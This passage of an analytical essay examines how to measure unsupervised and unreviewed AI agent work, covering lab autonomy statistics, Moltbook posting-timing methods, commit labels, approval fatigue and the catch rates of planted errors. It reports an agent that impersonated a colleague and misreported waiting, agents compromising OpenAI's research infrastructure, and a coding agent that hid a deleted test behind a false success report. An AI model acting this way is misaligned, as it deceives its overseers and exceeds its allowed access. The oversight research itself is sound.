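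OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it probably favours work with a clear test of success, such as fixing a program that crashes, over work such as choosing which experiment to run. If agents do better on the first kind, the published success rates overstate how often agents succeed at research as a whole.

In OpenAI's second report, from 18 November, the main measure is the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two groups, again sorted by estimated human effort:

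| Estimated human effort | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered even more than its size. Without help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The summary of Udinmwen's article says agents failed 75% of these coding tasks, which overstates the result because they may have completed some of them with help.

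Combining the two reports gives a rough estimate of how often agents succeeded at four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, they completed 35% of these tasks unaided. If more than half of successes still involved an intervention, as in the first report, then that 35% was less than half of all successes, and the overall success rate was above 70%. But the first report covers an earlier period, and agents may have needed less help by October.

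Like any count of interventions, these figures leave open whether anyone was watching.

### How much research AI leads at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. In between, AI first assists people, then collaborates with them, and at AL4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

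In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

For these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

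A second model guards against some mistakes, but the two models may miss the same things, and both depend on what staff wrote down. An engineer might tell colleagues on Slack that Claude fixed a fault without mentioning that it took four corrections, which would make Claude's role look larger than it was. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor these measurements, which would help.

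The rise from under 1% to 26% also depends on the threshold used. A task counts as led by AI only once it reaches AL4, so a modest improvement across many tasks just below that level could produce a very large jump. Claude's actual contribution may have grown more gradually.

The scale describes who does the work. At AL4, people supervise by definition, but the rating doesn't measure how long they spend supervising or whether they check the result, so the 26% doesn't show how much work went unwatched. Work below AL4 may also include long stretches that nobody followed, for instance when a person and an agent take turns and the person leaves for a meeting.

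### Agents that stop after a few steps

Many businesses give their agents much less freedom than the AI companies give theirs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. It focused on the 86 of 306 survey responses that concerned systems in production or being piloted. Of the 60 respondents in this group who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent runs for at most ten steps before a human has to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five.

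The 68% figure comes from only 60 answers, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%. The sample was not random, because many of the answers came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and the limits may well have loosened since.

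In the interviews, teams said they set such limits on purpose, mainly because they can't otherwise rely on their agents to be correct. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

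An agent limited to ten steps may still take all of them unwatched. Fifteen of the 20 systems could work while their users did something else, and some handled requests in overnight batches. In one case, the agent recommends a fix for a technical fault and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. The agent may reach its recommendation with nobody watching, so the unwatched share could be close to 100%, but the unreviewed share is zero if the engineer checks each recommendation properly.

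### Why a time horizon is not a running time

METR's time horizons often appear beside these figures, but they measure tasks by how long the work takes a human. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model itself may have needed only forty minutes. The tests also involve no human supervisor, so they don't measure how long anyone would leave the model alone in practice.

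METR measures tasks by how long they would take a human, but even specialists confuse this with how long an agent can work. jellyfishresearch uses METR's trend to predict that, by the end of 2026, an agent could keep working on one task for up to four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

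Runs can get shorter as a model's horizon grows, because a better model may finish the same task sooner. A worse model may take longer because it keeps making mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of the paper's examples, which a usage record would show as 22 minutes of autonomous work, an agent needed information from a colleague in a simulated company. It renamed its own chat account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

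METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that horizons are also getting harder to measure as models improve. Unsupervised time has no such limit, because anyone can leave an agent running for a week, however capable it is.

### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It advises governments against requiring a human to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Heavy supervision wastes people's time if Anthropic is right about the overhang, but may be preventing mistakes if it is wrong.

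Anthropic first points out that the longest turns grew steadily between October and January, with no jumps when new models came out. If ability were the only limit, each new model should have produced a jump, so the steady growth suggests that trust, habits and the product itself also played a part. But it shows only that people left the agent alone for longer, not that the agent did well. In later, less smooth data, jellyfishresearch found that the 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes soon after Claude Opus 4.7 appeared, then settled at around 90, within the range of the previous model. Users seem to have tried giving the new model longer tasks and then partly cut back, though the analysis can't show why.

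The results from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because they cover the agent's success as well as its autonomy. But the company released new models during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the agent had improved. In that case, its autonomy grew along with its ability, and it could not have handled more autonomy than staff gave it.

The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes in Claude Code, and suggests that people grant models less freedom than they can handle. In a note, it also says that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures, and this caution is justified. METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, and an agent working seven times faster would finish a task of 4 hours and 50 minutes in about 41 minutes. METR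 finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. If they are seven times faster, the longest turns in Claude Code were already about as long as the horizon would predict.

Most turns are far shorter, with a median of 45 seconds. This isn't a sign of distrust, since people may be asking for small tasks.

A 50% success rate is also a poor standard for deciding when to leave an agent alone. Few people would let an agent update a customer database overnight if it got the job right half the time. For such work, the length of task a model can complete 95% of the time is more relevant, and it is much shorter.

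*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) takes the opposite view to Anthropic. It tested leading models in realistic simulated workplaces and argues that businesses limit their agents partly because the models were not yet reliable enough for long autonomous work. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave much the same reason. But both sources predate the models of late 2026, and a team's belief about what its agent can handle may be out of date.

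Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, using Claude to annotate each one. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who read the record at the right moment might have rescued some of these runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents fail when left alone. The systems studied are also not the strongest now available.

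OpenAI's figures are more recent. In October 2026, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so a researcher who left every such task alone would presumably have been disappointed by most of the results. The case for stepping back is much stronger for monitoring training runs, where agents completed 79% of tasks unaided. An overhang may therefore exist for some kinds of work and not others, even within one company.

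Handling autonomy also takes more than completing the task, because a capable agent can still do something along the way that nobody would have approved. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training models.

The best support for Anthropic's view came after the study. When software took over most of the approvals in Claude Code, the agent worked nine times longer between interruptions, so the need to ask had evidently been cutting its runs short. Ordinary usage records can't show whether the work was equally good, because people choose which tasks to leave unsupervised and probably pick the ones they expect to go well. A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to close or light supervision and have someone check the results without knowing how closely each task was supervised.

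## Estimating human involvement from outside

Someone without access to a company's records can't see when a user approved or interrupted an agent, and can't read each action in context as Anthropic did. They can see what the agent published and when, sometimes the code that runs it, and any label saying that AI helped with the work. Researchers have tried to estimate human involvement from all three.

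### Timing on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. Ning Li used timestamps to investigate how much of this came from people prompting the agents. The study covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts over the first fourteen days.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule to work through a list of recurring tasks. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself posts at regular intervals, while an agent that a person prompts posts whenever the person feels like it. To measure regularity, Li took the intervals between each account's posts and calculated:

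coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from their mean, and dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient. If an account posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient is about 0.02. A second account that posts at intervals of 0.2, 12, 0.5 and 3.3 hours has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about 4.8 and its coefficient about 1.2. Because of the division, an account that posts roughly every thirty minutes can score as low as one that posts roughly every four hours.

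Li left out comments, which agents often write in reaction to others, and scored only accounts with at least five posts. This left 9,838 accounts, or 18% of the total. Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were unclear. Li had no accounts whose human involvement was already known, so Li could not test whether 0.5 and 1.0 were the right cutoffs. The autonomous share also ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on the part of the fortnight examined.

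### The shutdown test

Li's main check on the method uses an unplanned shutdown of Moltbook. After a security breach, the site went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected accounts that depended on human prompting to return at different times from scheduled ones. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall".

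The second figure, 36.9%, doesn't match Li's own definition, under which 54.8% of all scored accounts were irregular. No combination of Li's categories for the fourteen days gives 36.9%. It may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which covered only ten days. Irregular accounts were 2.4 times as common among early returners as overall if the baseline is 36.9%, but only 1.6 times as common if it is 54.8%.

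The shutdown may also have made accounts look irregular. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty normal intervals and one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.4, which Li would class as human-influenced. Even an agent that kept to this schedule for the whole fortnight, apart from the shutdown, would score just over 1. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap. If the gap stayed in, many accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown were counted as irregular because of the gap alone.

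The timing of the shutdown is also somewhat uncertain. Li's start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A restart on 2 February would fit the 44 hours. But *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes Moltbook posts dated 1 February, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. The platform therefore can't have been inactive throughout, and it is hard to know which accounts really returned in the first six hours.

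Even with perfect dates, the test would be weak evidence of who was writing the posts. The reset locked out scheduled agents too, so a quick return mostly shows that an owner was paying attention that day. The owner could have reconnected a fully automatic agent and left it to run unattended.

### Why irregular timing doesn't show a human

Lewis accepts that regular posting around the clock can prove automation, but objects that irregular posting doesn't prove human involvement. An agent may wake outside its schedule because another user mentioned it, or pause because it reached a limit on requests or its owner's laptop shut down. It may also wake on time, look at the site and decide not to post.

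That last possibility alone can defeat the method. If an agent wakes at exact intervals and posts each time with probability p, independently of what it did before, then:

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores about 0.71, so Li would class it as unclear. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. An agent that posts at one wake-up in ten scores about 0.95, and a few outages could easily push its score above 1 without any human involvement.

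Automated accounts can also post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their 40-day study and found that 99 had irregular timing. These accounts were plainly automated, with median intervals below four minutes. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them. We therefore can't generally infer from irregular timing that a human is at the keyboard, though this isn't a direct test of Li's scores, because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and used 0.7 as the threshold for irregularity.

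Li also traced six viral themes, including the consciousness claims and the religion, to the first account to post about each. None of these accounts was clearly regular, which Li takes as evidence that people were behind the themes. But two of the six had posted too little to score. If 15.3% of accounts are regular and human involvement had nothing to do with going viral, there would still be about a 51% chance that none of the other four was regular.

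The posting data support only a minimum estimate of automation. About 1,500 accounts posted so regularly that software was almost certainly scheduling the posts, and many of the others may have been automatic too. The 54.8% figure is not a usable estimate of how many accounts people were directing.

Li's evidence of coordination is also convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the study's first ten days. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran all four with a script. A person presumably chose to flood the site, but software did the posting, so these accounts were both human-influenced and automated.

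The timing of an agent's posts can help show what triggered them, but not what share of its work went unwatched or unreviewed. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may have an owner who reads everything it writes, while someone who prompted an agent at odd hours may never have looked at the result.

### Reading an agent's code

An outsider who can see an agent's code can check how much supervision it allows. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for creating agents. Three researchers scored each application by looking for particular settings in its code, without running it. One setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step ("always"), only about when to stop ("terminate"), or not at all ("never").

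| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications scored low, middle, high | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited access to the internet and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on interactions between agents | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
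| Human input | Always asks | Never asks | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

An agreement score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that the framework's settings don't reveal.

Seven of the ten applications were classified as never requesting human input, but all ten kept logs or displayed what the agents were doing, so someone could examine the work later even if nobody had approved it. Ten applications are too few to show how common this design is, especially since Cihon and colleagues chose five for their popularity and five because they seemed significant.

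Searching an application's settings for the word "always" can overstate human involvement. An agent with that setting may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application may also have one agent that consults the user while several subagents work without asking anyone.

Code inspection is better at ruling out supervision than at confirming it. If every agent is set to "never" and the application has no other approval step, nobody is approving actions, though someone may be following them live. If an agent can't continue without a reply, a person or a program must be replying, but the code won't show whether a person reads the request first. The operator may also be running a modified copy of the code.

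The method requires few resources, though, and avoids the risk of running an unfamiliar agent. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to extend the method to all open-source applications built with AutoGen. They also found that most developers kept the framework's default settings. The people who write a popular framework may therefore have more influence over how closely users supervise their agents than the developers who build on it do.

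### Counting contributions that carry an AI label

Open-source software projects publish a history of their changes. A developer records a change as a commit and can offer one or more commits to a project in a pull request, which others can discuss before accepting. Coding agents often leave a label in this history, for instance by adding themselves as co-author of a commit. Other agents work through their own accounts or leave a settings file in the project.

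The number of agent commits found depends heavily on which label researchers look for. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories. In the October 2025 data, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching for its account found only 28,154 of these (3.3%). Most of the rest had a label in the commit message. Some agents leave almost no trace in commits. In the December 2024 data, 28,909 projects had a settings file for the coding agent Cursor, yet the search found no commits labelled as Cursor's.

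Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex appears mainly in pull requests and Claude Code mainly in commits, so counting only pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show use of Claude Code. Even their total from both sources is a minimum, because they can't tell how much AI work is unlabeled.

Agent-written code goes unlabelled for ordinary reasons. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, point out that Claude Code signs its commits by default but lets users turn this off. Some projects instruct agents never to sign, and some developers commit the agent's code themselves.

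Researchers usually count unlabeled work as human. *Agentic Much?* (2026) does this after searching commits and pull requests for signs of an agent, so it can count undetected AI work as human. It can also make the opposite error, to a smaller extent, because when a pull request has an AI label, it counts all of the pull request author's commits in it as AI-assisted, including any the person wrote alone.

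Unlabelled work can distort a trend as well as a total:

labelled share = true AI share × share of AI work that carries a label

Suppose AI helps with 25% of commits and 80% of those are labeled as AI-assisted. Counting labels would put AI's share at 20%. If AI later helps with 50% of commits but only 40% of those are labeled, the estimate would still be 20%, even though AI's actual share has doubled.

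In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found signs of coding agents in 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, against 26% of older projects. Among the commits they had to count as human, the median number of lines added was 29 in new projects and 10 in older ones. They find it implausible that people changed how they work by this much, and suspect that many of these commits came from agents.

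If commits were larger in new projects just because developers were building from scratch, labelled AI commits should have been larger by a similar factor. Their median was only 42 lines, against 30 in older projects. This difference supports the suspicion that some AI work is unlabelled, but it doesn't show how much.

Another approach is to recognise AI work from its style. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in a widely used dataset disclosed an agent's help in their own text. Its detector, trained to find undisclosed AI work, had an F1 score of 0.85 using only the text of the pull request and 0.89 using other evidence as well. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for commits without an AI signature.

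Such detectors are more useful for estimating totals than for accusing individuals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unlabelled contributions came from agents, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of human work. It flags 45 agent contributions and 95 human ones, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong. A researcher who knows both error rates can still calculate the true total of 50 from the 140 flags. The error rates may change as new models write differently, so the researcher would have to keep measuring them.

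Even a perfect count of AI contributions would not show how much people supervised the work. Robbes and colleagues note that a commit shows only the final result, so it is hard to tell whether the developer watched the agent closely or edited its code. Discussion in a pull request can show that someone reviewed the work, but how much of that discussion is public depends on the agent. GitHub's Copilot opens draft pull requests and revises them in public, while Codex users tend to make revisions in private first. This explains much of the difference in acceptance rates in October 2025, when projects had accepted 86.6% of pull requests from Codex and 63.2% of those from Copilot. Without the drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%, so its lower overall rate does not necessarily mean that people scrutinised its work more strictly.

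## Whether recorded supervision catches errors

An approval in a log shows that someone clicked a button, but not whether they read and understood the command or clicked so that the agent would continue. Zhu and Cai warn against the similar mistake of treating a takeover button as proof that someone has effective control.

Supervision works when a person notices an error and puts it right before it does harm. The most direct measure of this is the catch rate:

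catch rate = errors a person caught in time ÷ errors present

Ordinary records rarely show how many errors were present. A log of 400 approvals looks the same whether the supervisor carefully checked 400 flawless actions or approved 400 actions with little checking and let 20 errors through. Because a supervisor who refuses every action catches every error, the share of errors caught should be reported alongside the share of sound actions refused.

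Noticing an error isn't enough either. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged that the work had gone off course, but no response corrected the mistake. The sample exaggerates the problem, since a run that someone rescued would probably not count as a failure. Still, it shows that warnings in a log don't mean the error was corrected.

### Approval by habit

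People who must repeatedly approve prompts for an agent to continue tend to stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. The habit is understandable when few prompts concern harmful actions. If one in 200 does, "yes" is the right answer 99.5% of the time. Reading 400 prompts for ten seconds each takes 67 minutes, while clicking "yes" on each after two seconds takes 13, and the answers differ on about two prompts.

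The best numbers come from medicine, where software reminds clinicians about tests and treatments. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and a further 10% less likely with each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. The number of reminders and their repetition therefore seem to have reduced acceptance more than a heavy workload or gradual desensitisation did.

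The study is observational, and the easiest response for its clinicians was to ignore the software, whereas the easiest response to an agent is to agree with it, since a refusal creates more work. If the same mechanism applies to agents, an operator should cut the number of prompts and avoid repeating them. Claude Code's switch to an automated monitor does this, but a person who sees a prompt after three hours without one may have no idea what the agent has been doing.

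### Trusting the agent's account

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring adds to it, because people agree more readily with an answer they see before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took similar shortcuts with coding agents, treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests.

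These shortcuts fail when the agent's own account is wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent, assigned to update a set of tests, reported that it had converted them, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A reviewer who read only the summary would have missed the deletion, and running the tests would not have revealed it, because the deleted test would no longer run.

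At a rate of 2%, a developer who relies on summaries for 100 such sessions has about an 87% chance of at least one severe case, if the cases arise independently.

Pushing people to think for themselves may help them catch an AI's errors more than better explanations do. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people made decisions with advice from an AI. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others used designs that pushed them to think for themselves, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that follows its users' preferences might remove them. The participants also judged only single pieces of advice, which is much easier than following an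 agent through hundreds of steps.

### Losing the skill to judge

A supervisor who no longer does the work may lose the ability to recognise bad work. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice but still has to handle the rare and difficult cases.

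Some of the clearest evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

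That is a large fall in a short time, perhaps too large for lost skill to explain all of it. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, and someone who gets worse at finding adenomas might still be good at spotting the software's false alarms. Doing the work and checking it are more closely linked when people review agents, because a reviewer needs to know how to do an analysis to find a step missing from it.

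Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This is much weaker support because brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person would catch. Their point about beginners is more persuasive. A junior analyst who delegates every analysis from the first week has no skill to lose and may never learn enough to supervise an agent.

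### More work than reviewers can read

Even an alert expert has limited time. A firm might use AI to double the number of code changes its developers submit and find that the share they later undo has not risen.

That would be good evidence against a collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that review still worked as well as before, because the reverted share depends on the quality of both the work and the checking. Suppose 100 changes used to arrive each week, 10 of them defective, and reviewers caught 8. Now 200 arrive, AI has halved the defect rate so that 10 are still defective, and hurried reviewers catch only 6. The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60% and four defects slip through each week instead of two, but they still amount to 2% of changes. The reverted share also leaves out defects that nobody notices or that someone patches instead of undoing the change.

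Reviewers who can't keep up have to either check fewer changes or check each one faster. Say 30 changes arrive in a day and a reviewer has four hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviewer can check 12 changes, and if they catch 80% of the errors in those, they catch 32% of all the errors. At eight minutes each, they can check all 30, and would do better even if they caught only half of the errors. Skimming is therefore sometimes the better policy, but not when the errors that matter take more than eight minutes to find, or when the reviewer can tell in advance which 12 changes are the most dangerous.

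A person supervising an agent has more to read than the finished product. Mitchell and colleagues list the model's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and the messages it exchanged with other agents. This material is dense, and parts of it can change or disappear while the agent works.

### The case that supervision wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues connect these problems in one argument, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over the work, the supervisor practises less and knows less about the current state of the task, and then approves more readily. Many companies use approvals and other user behaviour to evaluate their agents, and sometimes to train them. If a tired supervisor's approval counts as a success, training can favour whatever gets tired supervisors to approve, such as confident summaries and plans that leave out awkward details,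 which makes the next supervisor's job even harder.

Evidence from aviation, medicine and other fields with long experience of automation gives the early steps reasonable support. The claim about training is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". A company could test it by comparing approvals with an independent check of the same work. If approval rates rise over successive models while the independent check finds no fewer errors, the loop may be real.

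They propose remedies for both agent developers and the organisations that use agents. A developer could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or ask them what assumption their approval rests on before an action with serious consequences. It could also group related actions so that users review each logical unit of work together, and have software check anything that doesn't need judgement. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. It could also ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work, as the overnight researcher does because they want to publish.

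Some of these remedies conflict. Extra questions keep people thinking, but too many will cause the fatigue they are meant to prevent, so they probably belong only at the few points where a mistake would be serious. Employers could also monitor reviewers, for example by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. Reviewers who know that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while doing something else.

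A sceptic could reply that people learned when to trust search engines and will learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle how well people will adapt. Finding out would require measuring how often the same supervisors catch errors over several months. The remedies need the same test, since most of them come from research on other kinds of automation.

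### Do interruptions show active monitoring?

Anthropic's records of Claude Code use seem to support the opposite conclusion. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more turns, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". In its view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

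The reasons for interruptions weaken this interpretation. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns. If they do so for the same reasons as everyone else, their interruptions supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

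Even that figure doesn't measure the errors people missed. Suppose 10% of turns contain a serious error and users interrupt 9% of turns. They may have interrupted nine tenths of the faulty turns or none of them.

The finding is decent evidence that many experienced users still supervise their agents to some extent. It doesn't show that they catch more errors than beginners do, and it is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Users could interrupt more often while catching a smaller share of errors, especially if they also set harder tasks. A direct comparison would give beginners and experienced users the same runs, with known errors in them.

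### The oversight gap

An organisation also needs to know whether it is supervising enough. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research and development needs and the oversight it actually gets:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Oversight here means understanding the work and exercising informed control over it. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight an organisation achieves from its oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools it has available. An organisation may leave some of that capacity unused because of cost or negligence. If a laboratory needs 100 hours of review a week, has reviewers free for 60 and uses them for 40, the gap is 60 hours. Hiring could cover 40 of those hours, and managers could cover the other 20 by using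 the reviewers they already have.

Hours are only a proxy for oversight, which has no natural unit. Chan and colleagues concentrate on changes rather than setting an absolute level of demand for oversight, since people disagree about how much delay extra safety is worth. Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap. It can widen the gap because agents produce more work to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. It can narrow the gap because agents may come to make fewer mistakes, and they leave far more extensive records than a human colleague would.

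Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which are directly relevant to supervision. One uses software that classifies what is on researchers' screens to measure how they spend their time, including how much goes to reviewing AI output. This indicates effort, but it has to be compared with the volume of work. If the share of time spent on review rises from 10% to 15% while output triples, each piece of work gets half as much review time on average. The software also can't detect whether someone is concentrating or just looking at the screen, it misses any thinking done away from the screen, and employees may reasonably object to it.

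Another metric is a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval or review, including no review at all. A company can compile this list fairly easily, and a change from "a person must approve" to "no review" is a useful warning that the need for other forms of oversight may have grown. The list shows what the rules allow, but not how carefully people check the actions that still need their approval.

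### Counting defects by level of review

For the metric closest to the catch rate, a company would take a random sample of AI-generated outputs and record what kind of human review each one had, how much AI helped with the review, and any defects. For each defect, it would record how serious it was and whether it was found during review, before release or after release. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight, partly because people may disagree about what counts as a defect, particularly in a scientific paper.

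Suppose a company does this for 1,000 outputs:

| Level of human review | Outputs | Defective outputs found during review | Defective outputs found later | Share with a known defect | Share with a defect that escaped review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 20 | 4% | 4% |
| Quick look | 300 | 6 | 18 | 8% | 6% |
| Detailed check | 200 | 24 | 6 | 15% | 3% |

The work that gets the most review tends to have the most known defects, partly because reviewers find defects that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The share of defects that escaped review is a better measure, but it still makes a quick review look worse than no review.

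One likely reason is that staff send risky work for review and let simple work through. Another is that nobody has searched the unreviewed work for defects. If an independent auditor carefully checks a random 50 of the 500 unreviewed outputs and finds defects in five, the best estimate is that 50 of the 500 are defective, compared with the 20 already known. The estimate is rough, since five in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%.

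The company would have to audit the other two groups in the same way before comparing the groups. To measure the effect of review itself, it could randomly assign similar outputs to a quick look or a detailed check. If the detailed checks leave far fewer defects, they are worth the extra effort. Once its procedure is consistent, the company can also track defects over time. A rise under the same level of review suggests that the work now needs more oversight.

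### Planting known errors

Testers can measure the catch rate without waiting for hidden defects to surface. They insert errors into work before it is reviewed, keep a private list of them, and count how many the reviewer finds. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Airports have long tested screeners the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose an operator plants 40 errors over several weeks, and the reviewers catch 26. Their catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 78%. If they also found 13 real errors in the same work, the operator can estimate the total number of real ones:

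estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ catch rate for planted errors = 13 ÷ 0.65 = 20

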